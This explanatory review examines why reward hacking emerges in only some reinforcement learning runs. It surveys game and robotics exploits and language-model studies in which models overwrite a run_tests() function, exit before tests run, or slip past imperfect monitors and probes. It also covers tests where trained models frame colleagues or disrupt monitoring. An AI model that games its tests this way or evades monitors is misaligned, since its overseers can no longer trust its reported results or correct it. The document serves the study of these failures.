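# Why Some Reinforcement Learning Runs Discover Reward Hacks and Others Do Not

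## What does it mean for a reward hack to emerge in only some runs?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. For example, passing a set of tests stands in for correct code, and a good user rating stands in for a helpful answer. When a model learns to raise the score without doing what its designers wanted, researchers call this reward hacking. It is now common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. According to an audit the report also cites, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a known answer for 63 percent of its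 successful solutions on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

Those figures describe finished models, so they don't show whether training the same model again in the same way would have produced the same behavior. Training involves random choices throughout, so two runs with identical settings can produce one model that hacks often and another that rarely does.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built a small setting where this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can write this function itself. If the answer contains its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, and a version that checks nothing will pass any code. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of its answers.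 With no countermeasure, every run they observed learned to do it. The results varied when they added a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time and penalized every answer it flagged. Of three runs that differed only in their random seed, one learned to hack and two did not. The three finished models hacked 15 percent of the time on average, but this figure probably doesn't match any of them, since most runs in the study either did not learn to hack or ended up hacking between 40 and 60 percent of the time.

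### The training loop

A run is one complete training of a model, from its starting weights to the last step. At each step, the program draws some tasks, and the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a reward. An update rule then changes the model's weights slightly, making rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model produces the rollouts for the next step. In the LeetCode experiments, each step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and a run lasted 200 steps, for a total of about 51,000 rollouts. Because the model generates its own training data, an exploit can receive a reward only if it appears in a rollout.

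The recipe is everything the experimenter fixes in advance: the starting model, the tasks and their order (or the rule for sampling them), the reward, the algorithm, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The random seed is the number that starts the program's random number generators. Changing the seed changes the random choices, such as which words the model samples, but not the recipe.

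The line between recipe and chance is partly a convention. In *SimHack*, a study of when hacking takes over a run, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) count the exact order of the prompts as part of the recipe, so two shuffles of the same problems make two recipes. A team that uses the random seed to set the prompt order would treat runs on those two shuffles as two draws from one recipe, and so would see more variation between seeds.

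Training uses a proxy reward, a score meant to measure the designers' true goal. A reward hack, or exploit, is a strategy that earns high proxy reward without achieving that goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal account of the gap between the two in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy (way of behaving) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms, but the proxy counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

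They also proved that hackability is nearly unavoidable over the set of all policies that may act at random. A pair of true and proxy rewards escapes it only if both rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is constant. Under this definition, a pair is hackable if switching from some possible policy to another would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, whatever path training takes. Almost any imperfect proxy meets this condition, so the reason one seed hacks and another does not must lie in what happens during the run.

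### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Wong and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics problems. Some other algorithms train a second network, a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt:

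advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage, meaning those that scored above their group's average, more likely, and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, because the standard deviation is zero when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. The advantages are then all zero too, so the model learns nothing from that prompt at that step.

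Deng and colleagues reused the run_tests() loophole with a reward of half a point for code that compiles, plus three points for passing either the real tests or the model's own replacement. If 15 of 16 rollouts on a hard problem compile but fail, and one overwrites the tests and passes, the group mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. The hack then gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. (*OR Else* (2026) points out that conventions for the standard deviation differ; dividing by 15 instead of 16 when computing it would give the hack +3.75.) If eight of those failures had instead been correct solutions, nine rollouts would earn the full 3.5 points and the hack's advantage would fall to +0.88.

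Each of the eight honest solutions would also get +0.88, because nothing in the formula distinguishes them from the hack. The formula also gives a single hack its largest push on problems that the model cannot yet solve honestly. The size of the push depends on which prompt the hack appears on and what the other 15 rollouts contain, both of which can change with the seed.

### Hack rate and per-run probability

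The hack rate is the share of rollouts at a single step of a single run that contain the exploit. The per-run probability is the share of a recipe's runs that would reach a stated level of hacking within a stated number of steps. Because both are percentages, "this recipe hacks 40 percent of the time" could refer to either. The table below shows invented data for five runs of one recipe over 200 steps.

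| Seed | Hack rate, step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | First step at 10% or more | First step at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 71% | 94% | 112 | 128 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | none |
| 3 | 1% | 64% | 93% | 96% | 74 | 92 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 24% | 181 | none |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | none | none |

The average hack rate at step 200 is 43 percent, but no run is close to it. Two of the five runs passed 50 percent, which suggests that a run has about a 40 percent chance of doing so, though five runs give only a rough estimate. If a second recipe's five runs all climbed slowly to 43 percent, its average would be the same, but none of its runs would have reached 50 percent. Starting a run of the first recipe is a gamble between a nearly clean model and a nearly useless one, while the second recipe would produce a mediocre model every time. Researchers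 call an outcome bimodal when it falls into two clusters, as it does here with seeds 1 and 3 in one and seeds 2 and 5 in the other. An average over seeds summarizes such an outcome poorly, so it is better to list the runs.

The hack rate also depends on what counts as a hack. Wong and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack only if its code failed the real tests and passed the model's own tests. By that definition, the models they trained without a countermeasure hacked about 79 percent of the time. In another 14 percent of rollouts, the code was correct but the model also wrote a replacement test function. Deng and colleagues count such a rollout as a hack if the replacement is weaker than the real tests, so their definition could put the same models' hack rate as high as 93 percent.

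### Onset

Comparing when runs start hacking requires a definition of onset. Deng and colleagues define it as the first step at which the hack rate reaches a chosen threshold. They set the threshold at one half and call the resulting step t50. In the table, t50 is 128 for seed 1 and 92 for seed 3.

The choice of threshold matters most for runs like seed 4, which passed 10 percent at step 181 but never reached 50 percent. Three of the five runs have an onset at the 10 percent threshold, but only two do at 50 percent. The length of the run matters too. If the experimenter had stopped every run at step 100, only seed 3 would have crossed either threshold. The estimated per-run probability can therefore be 20, 40 or 60 percent depending on the threshold and the number of steps, which have nothing to do with the model, so a percentage reported without both is close to meaningless.

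Low thresholds can produce false positives. With 256 rollouts in a step, three hacks are enough to cross a 1 percent threshold, and three hacks can appear by chance and then disappear. A threshold of one half avoids these false positives but registers the change late. Wong and colleagues use a different criterion, counting a run as having hacked once hacking rollouts outnumber correct ones within a step. On hard problems that can happen well before t50, for instance when 10 percent of rollouts hack, 5 percent are correct and the rest fail.

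A run that ends before its onset is censored. Its onset time, if it has one, comes after the last step. Deng and colleagues set the onset of such a run to the last step, which is convenient for scoring predictions but means the values need careful interpretation. Under that rule, the t50 values in the table are 92, 128, 200, 200 and 200, so the median is 200, which is just the length of the run. If the experimenter had trained for 400 steps and the last three runs had still not reached onset, the median would have been 400.

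### Whether, when and which

Runs of the same recipe can differ in whether the model learns an exploit at all. In *HACKTRACE*, a paper on detecting hacks in generated code, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten seeds of one recipe. The prompt showed the model one test and the reward depended mainly on passing it, while further tests stayed hidden. After 120 steps, seven runs were hacking and two had collapsed and passed nothing. The tenth was labeled "alive and honest", but it passed the visible test on only 8 percent of the problems and the full set of tests on none. So the three runs that did not hack did not solve any problems either. The share of runs that hacked is seven in ten, or seven in eight if the collapsed runs are excluded.

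Runs can also differ in when they start hacking. Wong and colleagues saw their unprotected runs start after roughly 80 to 100 steps, a fairly narrow window. The spread can be wider. Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each and repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two halves. The median t50 of one half differed from that of the other by 24 percent on average, and by 45 percent for the recipe that put the most hackable prompts last. If training stops between the early onsets and the late ones, only some runs will have hacked, so some that appear never to hack might have done so with more training.

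The least studied difference between runs is which exploit the model finds. A loophole can usually be exploited in several ways. In the LeetCode experiments, the model's replacement tests sometimes returned immediately, sometimes checked a few hard-coded cases, and sometimes printed results without checking them. In some runs, the model first paired correct answers with a fake test, then gave up on correct answers toward the end. In one run that used a language model as the monitor, responses grew far longer than in other runs, and that monitor was worse at catching hacks in long responses. A detector written for one exploit will misclassify a run that found a different one as clean.

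### Clean runs and successful interventions

A single clean run is weak evidence that a recipe is safe. At the 40 percent probability of hacking in the invented table, six in ten first runs would show no hacking. A run can also look clean because training was too short or failed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small reproduction of a method against reward hacking, found no hacking in its runs with a learned approval signal, but it trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The paper acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

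Chance can also distort how well a safety intervention seems to work. Jiang and colleagues also trained ten seeds with a penalty for dishonest-looking answers, and two of those hacked, compared with seven of ten without it. The penalty very likely helped, but a team that trained only one run of each kind could have missed this. In 56 of the hundred possible pairs, only the plain run hacks. In 38, both runs hack or neither does, so the penalty would seem to do nothing. In the other six, only the penalized run hacks, so the penalty would seem to cause the hacking. Wong and colleagues likewise found that looking at a single run in their own comparisons "would often have led to incorrect conclusions."

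An effect can be statistically significant within one run and still differ in other runs. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies the faithfulness of a model's reasoning rather than reward hacking, trained three seeds under a reward for accuracy and estimated how much behavior depended on that reasoning. The estimates were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant against its own controls. A researcher with only the second seed would have reported a significant effect in the opposite direction from the other two.

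## Which exploits appeared in only some runs of evolutionary and classical deep reinforcement learning?

Researchers who trained game players and simulated robots shared stories about strange exploits long before anyone trained language models on programming problems. Most of these stories describe a single agent. To estimate how likely a run is to find an exploit, we also need to know how many runs of the same recipe the researchers trained and how many of those runs found it. A case is "counted" if both numbers are known and an "anecdote" if either is missing, even when there is good evidence that the exploit happened.

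### A scoring bug in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. At each iteration, the program made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to each copy's weights, and had each copy play one episode. It then replaced the network with a weighted average of the 50 best copies. A copy's weight in that average depended only on its rank, so the top copy contributed about 8 percent no matter how far it outscored the others.

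In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the color of every cube. One trained network completed the first level and then kept hopping, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, for a reason the researchers could not identify. The cubes blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out.

The researchers trained three networks with identical settings and tested each for 30 episodes. The networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, so only one of the three had found the bug. They also trained three networks with a different evolution strategy, developed at OpenAI, and the best of those averaged 12,775 points, far too low for a network using the bug. The OpenAI algorithm could still be just as prone to finding it, because even with the same one-in-three chance per run, all three runs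 would miss the bug about 30 percent of the time.

A shorter experiment would have missed the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved a copy of each of the three networks within the first fifth of training, and none of those copies averaged more than 8,000 points.

Even the run that found the bug exploited it in only eight of its 30 test episodes, a hack rate of about 27 percent. The network was the same in every episode, and only the starting conditions differed. The eight episodes with the exploit scored nearly a million points each and the other 22 scored low, so no single episode came near the average of 263,000. If the training episodes resembled the test episodes, this run never reached t50, and a study using that threshold would have recorded no onset in any of the three runs.

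In another solution from the same paper, the agent stops trying to complete the level and waits for an enemy to come close, then jumps off the platform. The enemy follows it and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the kill earn it a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick. The researchers describe this behavior and link to a video, but don't say in how many runs the agent learned it.

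### Odd gaits in simulated walkers

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, did far more training runs. Their controller was a single matrix that converted the state of a simulated body into motor commands. The algorithm tried random changes to the matrix, each paired with its opposite, and moved the matrix toward the changes that earned more reward. Half of their runs on a simulated humanoid reached a good score within 21 minutes on one 48-processor machine, which was fast enough for them to run 100 seeds for each of six movement tasks.

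In an experiment by Mania and colleagues, training succeeded on about 70 percent of seeds for five of the tasks and on 20 percent for the sixth, a two-legged walker. The humanoid learned many distinct gaits in different runs, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared on the seeds where training was slower. Mania and colleagues argue that their experiment highlights how common such gaits are, but they don't report how many seeds produced each one. The share of failed runs can't be used instead, because it includes runs that would have reached a high reward with more training.

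It's also debatable whether these gaits are exploits. A humanoid that hops on one leg is still moving forward, which is what the task rewards, so the hop is a reward hack only if the designers wanted something closer to human walking.

The same researchers found a clearer exploit, but they didn't count how often it appeared either. The standard humanoid reward includes a bonus of 5 points for every time step in which the body has not fallen over. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore receives almost 5,000 points, about twice the 2,500 that an earlier study had used as its threshold for this task. The algorithm did find policies that stood still, so Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training. Their largest experiment, which used a hundred seeds, was trained without the bonus, so it can't show how often the original reward would have produced a motionless humanoid.

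Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a single run of HalfCheetah, a task that rewards a two-legged robot for its forward speed. The robot flipped over and drove itself along on its back. Irpan guesses at how this happened. Early in training, falling forward earned more than standing still, so the robot learned to fall forward every time. It then learned to add a burst of force that turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was landing on its back in every episode, learning to push itself along from there was easier than learning to get up and run.

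Irpan doesn't consider this reward hacking, because to Irpan the term implies a clever solution that earns more than the intended one. The cheetah was stuck in a poor local optimum, a strategy that small changes cannot improve. If running upright earns more than moving on its back, better exploration could later lead the robot to run upright, and the reward would reinforce the change. But the Q*bert bug earned nearly 60 times as much per episode as the next-best run's average, so the reward favored exploiting the bug over returning to normal play.

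Irpan does count runs for a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, where seven of ten seeds worked and three failed. The failures show that chance alone can decide whether a run succeeds, but Irpan doesn't describe any of them as having found an exploit. Studies of how benchmark scores vary with the seed also don't show which runs found exploits, since a low score can come from many different behaviors.

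### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each time step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers earned the reverse. The agents learned to use the boxes and ramps in the environment, although the reward had no term for doing so. The hiders built shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by moving the ramps far away and locking them in place.

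The researchers expected the contest to end there, after roughly 110 million episodes. By about 380 million, the seekers had found a flaw in the simulated physics. An agent could move itself without touching the ground, and any box it held moved with it. Seekers climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box, grabbed it and "surfed" to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. If the researchers had stopped when they expected the contest to end, every run would have ended before box surfing appeared.

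Baker and colleagues trained three seeds and plotted each one as a separate dotted line, but they describe a single sequence of six strategies and don't state how many seeds reached each stage, or when. In the statistics they tracked, box surfing shows up only as a slight rise in how far boxes move during the main part of the game, so counting the runs that learned it would probably require watching the agents play.

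The strategies that emerged depended on the version of the environment. Of the seven versions tested, the three with randomly placed walls produced all six strategies. Of the four without walls, one produced four strategies and the others produced only two each. This shows that changing the environment can remove the conditions for an exploit. It doesn't show how much runs in the same environment differ, because there is only one reported result per version.

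An experiment by Lanctot and colleagues, which Irpan recounts, shows differences between seeds more directly. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in five runs that differed only in the random seed. Agents that had trained together moved toward each other and fired, but agents from different runs did not do this when paired. The agents had learned habits that worked only against their own training partners.

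### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Economists have produced a much larger count. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms selling competing products. Each firm let a program set its price in every period. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards. In this case the table had an entry for each of 15 possible prices in each of 225 situations, where a situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. After each period, the program updated one entry:

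new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets the speed of learning and δ sets how much future profit matters. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually switched to those with the highest estimates. A session, which corresponds to a run, ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

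The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They still settled on prices almost always above the competitive level, though rarely as high as a monopoly would charge. In the experiment the researchers examined most closely, the average profit gain was 0.85, on a scale from 0 (the competitive outcome) to 1 (the monopoly outcome).

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs might also overcharge. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices after several periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could punish the other, prices fell close to the competitive level.

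The programs' strategy was unwanted, but it was not a bug. The reward was the firm's own profit, and the programs increased it as a firm would want. The outcome counts as a reward hack only if the true goal includes fair prices for customers.

Collusion appeared in nearly every session, so it is not itself an example of an exploit that only some runs find. The sessions differed in the form it took:

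| Pattern at the end of the session | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Share of these sessions in which both programs were responding optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 0.87 | 69% |
| Each charges a different constant price | 36.6% | 0.86 | 66% |
| Prices alternate in a two-period cycle | 23.8% | 0.85 | 29% |
| Prices follow a longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.79 | 3% |

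How often the programs collude depends heavily on how collusion is defined. Prices are above the competitive level in almost every session. In about half of the sessions, each program is also playing its best response to the other. The two programs settle on one shared, constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. These differences can't be due to a small sample, since there were 1,000 sessions.

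The strategies behind the prices varied even more. Calvano and colleagues found that each pair of programs punished price cuts in its own way, depending on the history of that session. When they averaged the strategies over all sessions, the average was almost flat and the punishments disappeared.

### Sorting the cases

The best-known example of reward hacking in a game is an anecdote from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) about an agent trained on CoastRunners. This boat-racing game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei don't say how many agents they trained or whether others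 finished the race.

According to DeepMind (2020), the points for targets had changed the optimal policy, so that going in circles became the best way to play. This explains why an agent would keep circling once it had found the lagoon, but not how many runs would find it. The Q*bert bug also earned far more points than ordinary play, and two of three runs didn't find it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains many more stories of this kind. It presents 32 anecdotes about surprising results, drawn from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In one, creatures that were supposed to walk grew tall and fell over, because the score measured their average speed. In another, a program that was supposed to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty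 list contains nothing out of order. Most entries don't give the number of runs, and some use only a word such as "occasionally", which could mean one run in five or one in five hundred.

| Behavior | Runs of one recipe | Runs that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert scoring bug (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | 3 | 1 |
| Same bug, OpenAI's evolution strategy | 3 | 0 |
| Prices above the competitive level (Calvano and colleagues) | 1,000 | nearly all |
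| Hopping, backward or swirling humanoid (Mania and colleagues) | 100 | no count |
| Box surfing (Baker and colleagues) | 3 | no count |
| Humanoid standing still (Mania and colleagues) | no count | no count |
| Cheetah running on its back (Irpan) | no count | at least 1 |
| Boat circling in a lagoon (OpenAI) | no count | at least 1 |
| Most entries in the digital evolution collection (Lehman and colleagues) | no count | at least 1 |

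Only the Q*bert bug and the pricing algorithms come with counts of how many runs showed the behavior. Of the two, only the Q*bert bug appeared in some runs and not others, and that finding is based on three runs of each algorithm.

### Why a catalogue of anecdotes cannot give a frequency

An anecdote proves that an exploit is possible under some training setup. Collecting more anecdotes extends the list of possible exploits, but we still wouldn't know how many runs were done in total. The editors accepted 32 of 90 submitted stories, about 36 percent, for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. That percentage measures how many stories they accepted, not how often exploits appeared. The researchers who submitted the stories may have done thousands of other runs in which nothing odd happened.

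Suppose one laboratory trains 50 runs of a recipe that has a 2 percent chance of producing an exploit in each run, and a second laboratory trains a single run of a recipe with a 60 percent chance. The first laboratory has about a 64 percent chance of seeing the exploit at least once, so the two are about equally likely to have an exploit to report. Either report would add one entry to the catalogue, even though the second recipe is 30 times as likely to produce an exploit in any given run.

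Counting the agents in a story doesn't help either, because many agents can come from one discovery. An evolutionary run contains a whole population, whose members share ancestors and often a test environment. In one story collected by Lehman and colleagues, researchers scored evolving programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores because one of them had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when the files were missing. All of those perfect scores came from one discovery in one run.

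It is also hard to learn how often an exploit appears because a researcher who finds one normally fixes the reward or the simulator and starts again, which changes the recipe. One experimenter in the collection tried to evolve jumping creatures by scoring the height of their center of gravity. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. The experimenter then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and evolution produced creatures with long poles for bodies that fell headfirst and swung their feet into the air. The catalogue records both exploits, but to learn how often either one emerges, the experimenter would have had to keep the faulty score and run it many more times, which someone trying to evolve jumping creatures has little reason to do.

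## Which language-model runs have diverged in this way?

In some language-model experiments, researchers left a known loophole open, repeated the same training recipe several times and counted the runs that learned to exploit it. The older literature has few experiments of this kind. Each recipe was usually run only two to ten times. The results are also easy to misread, because the same studies compare different models, prompts and penalties, and a difference between models can be mistaken for a difference between seeds.

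### Three seeds per condition

The LeetCode experiments with the run_tests() loophole first appeared in a forum post, *Steering RL Training*, which compared countermeasures. Each condition had three runs of 200 steps, and the model hacked in every run without a countermeasure.

Most of the countermeasures used a monitor that labeled each rollout as a hack or not. With a penalty, a flagged rollout lost three points, which canceled the reward for passing the tests. With screening, the training program left flagged rollouts out of the update. The researchers tried each of five monitors with both methods. The first checked every answer against the real tests, so its labels were exact. The second and third were copies of the first with some labels flipped at random, which made them 90 and 70 percent accurate. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations,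 and the fifth was a language model acting as a judge. The table shows how many runs still hacked in more than 20 percent of their test answers after training.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Exact with errors added (90 or 70 percent accurate) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Probe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Language-model judge | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All monitors | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

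The 1 of 6 for screening comes from subtracting the probe and judge counts from the post's total of four. Most of these 30 runs were all-or-nothing.

Only splits within a single condition, such as the one run in three that hacked when a probe did the screening, are differences between seeds. The gap between the two columns is a difference between settings, and the evidence for it is weak. If penalties and screening worked equally well, five breakouts among 30 runs would still split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 about a third of the time.

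The post describes the one penalty run that learned to hack, which used the 90 percent accurate monitor. At around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks, and these kept their full reward. By about step 100, hacks made up 20 percent of the rollouts, or roughly 50 out of 256. With that many hacks, their average reward settled at 0.8 points, since nine in ten earned 0.5 after the penalty and one in ten earned 3.5. A failed answer earned 0.5, so the updates kept making hacks more likely relative to failures. The other two seeds trained under the same rewards and did not hack, so the rewards alone can't explain why this run did.

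The post also describes runs with inoculation prompting, in which researchers add a system prompt that invites the model to hack during training, then remove it afterwards. All but one of these runs learned to hack with the prompt in place. Without it, some runs hacked rarely and others almost always. The runs also used different prompts, so the seed accounts for only part of that spread.

Other comparisons in the post use one run each. When the prompt explained that run_tests() checks the answers through assert statements, the trained model hacked about 21 percent of the time, much less than with the other loopholes and wordings. The wording or an unusual seed could explain the difference, and one run is not enough to tell which.

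### Ten seeds per condition

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the work on a larger scale in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten seeds per condition and 400 steps per run. On the standard set of hard problems, the model hacked the reward in all ten unmonitored runs. The researchers then trained it on 992 easier problems, where its starting performance was 49 percent, compared with 20 percent on the hard set. With the same loophole and reward, the model hacked in only six of ten runs.

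The drop from ten hacking runs to six is a difference between recipes. It fits the arithmetic of GRPO, which reinforces a hack less when other rollouts in its group have solved the problem honestly. The split between the six runs that hacked and the four that did not is a difference between seeds, probably the cleanest on record for a language model because no monitor complicated it. The seed in this paper also sets the order of the training problems, so the runs differed in more than the words the model sampled. They would count as ten recipes under the convention of Deng and colleagues, whose 325 runs also show onset varying between repeats.

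Wong and colleagues continued all ten runs on the easier problems to 800 steps, and each run's hacking rate barely changed, which suggests that the four clean runs were not just late to start hacking. The extension is valuable because most studies stop at a fixed step and leave open whether clean runs would hack later. I would be more confident in the result if the learning rate had stayed constant.

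The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it as training goes on. If the extension continued from the low end of that schedule, the extra 400 steps gave the four runs little chance to change.

The larger sample also contradicted an earlier result. In the forum post, screening with the exact monitor looked safe because the three runs hacked in only 0.9 percent of test answers on average. In the 2026 paper, hacking became common in four of ten such runs. If the true chance of this is 40 percent, three runs would all avoid it about one time in five, so the first result may have been luck. The later runs were also twice as long, which gave hacking more time to appear.

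Hacking can spread even when the training program discards every hack, because the researchers define a hack narrowly. An answer that solves the problem and also replaces run_tests() doesn't count as one, so it stays in the update and earns the full reward. In the runs where hacking broke out, the model learned from such answers to replace the tests habitually. Many of its wrong solutions then replaced the tests too, which made them hacks.

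The two studies also got different results from probe-based penalties, because of the probes' training data rather than the seeds. The penalty stopped hacking in all three runs of the forum post, while most runs with a probe penalty in the 2026 paper hacked. The forum post's probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, whereas the 2026 paper's probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own environment, it also suppressed hacking, both on the seeds that had supplied the examples and on new ones.

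### Seeds that agree on hacking and differ in what else they learn

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they used open models and programming-contest problems with three loopholes. A solution could exit before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or alter the test report to show a pass.

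In one setting, the researchers first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks so that it would know about them. They then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model and no mention of the hacks in the prompt. The models were the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 and the 20B and 120B versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All four Olmo runs learned to hack, but none of the four GPT-OSS runs did.

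Both seeds of each model gave the same result, so this is a difference between models. Two seeds are weak evidence of consistency, though, because a model that hacked in half of its runs would still give matching results half the time. The models also differed in more than their family, since the Olmo models started from checkpoints that had not yet gone through the usual assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models were finished products.

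The training setup also mattered. Through a configuration mistake, the researchers also trained the document-trained models with a prompt that described the hacks, and all four learned to hack. Even the four-out-of-four result for Olmo came from a setup that the researchers had tuned until hacking appeared reliably, by switching to harder problems, enlarging the GRPO groups and changing a setting to encourage exploration.

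The Olmo seeds behaved differently from one another after training. The table shows their results on two tests of misbehavior and an overall score averaged over several tests. In Frame Colleague, the model can frame a co-worker, and in Monitor Disruption, it can interfere with a monitoring system.

| Setting | Model and seed | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
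| Documents only | Olmo-7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Documents only | Olmo-7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Documents only | Olmo-32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Documents only | Olmo-32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Documents and prompt | Olmo-7B, seed 1 | 44% | 2% | 10.1% |
| Documents and prompt | Olmo-7B, seed 2 | 71% | 3% | 14.8% |

With documents only, the two Olmo-7B runs differ by 26 points on Frame Colleague but by less than three on the overall score, partly because the run that did worse on one test did better on another. The 26-point gap is probably too large to be noise in the test itself. The results are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 attempts per model, and with that many attempts two equal models would rarely differ so much by chance. Some of the gap could come from timing, because the researchers chose by hand which checkpoint to test, aiming for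 just after hacking peaked.

The seeds' order reverses in the last two rows, where seed 2 is worse. The same seed number leads to different random choices once the prompt changes, so it makes no sense to look for a seed that misbehaves under every recipe.

### A run that learned the hack and lost it

Golechha and colleagues also trained the models without the documents, using a system prompt that described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. They tried three strengths of the KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting from its original behavior, on each of the four models. Every model learned to hack under most of these penalty strengths. One Olmo-32B run learned the hack and then stopped using it.

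The sweep varied the penalty and not the seed, so it does not show that this run differed by chance, although another seed with the same penalty might have kept the hack. The researchers saw a related pattern, which they cannot explain, in several long runs. Reward collapsed to almost nothing, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before.

Whether such runs count as hacking runs depends on how a study measures hacking. A study that records the first step above a threshold would count the Olmo-32B run as a hacking run if it crossed that threshold, while a study that tests only the final model would count it as clean. The collapse-and-recovery runs could be classified either way, depending on when training stopped.

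### When hacking does not appear at all

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce hacking on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Every problem had a flawed checker and a secure one, and the researchers measured hacking by the gap between the two rewards. They worked mainly with the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, varied the hyperparameters and the mix of exploits, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for hacks.

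In EleutherAI's example run, the gap between the two checkers grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because part of it came from genuine attempts whose bugs the weak tests missed. This negative result is useful to report beside the successes, because researchers who fail to produce hacking have less reason to publish. But EleutherAI doesn't report how many runs it did per recipe. The probability of hacking per run could have been zero, or hacking might have appeared with longer training.

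Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, hacked in all ten unmonitored runs on hard LeetCode problems, so the result doesn't mean that Qwen 3 models resist hacking. One likely reason for the contrast is that a single exploit worked on every problem in the LeetCode experiments, while EleutherAI's problems had 26 types of exploit among them, so a trick that worked on one problem would often fail on the next.

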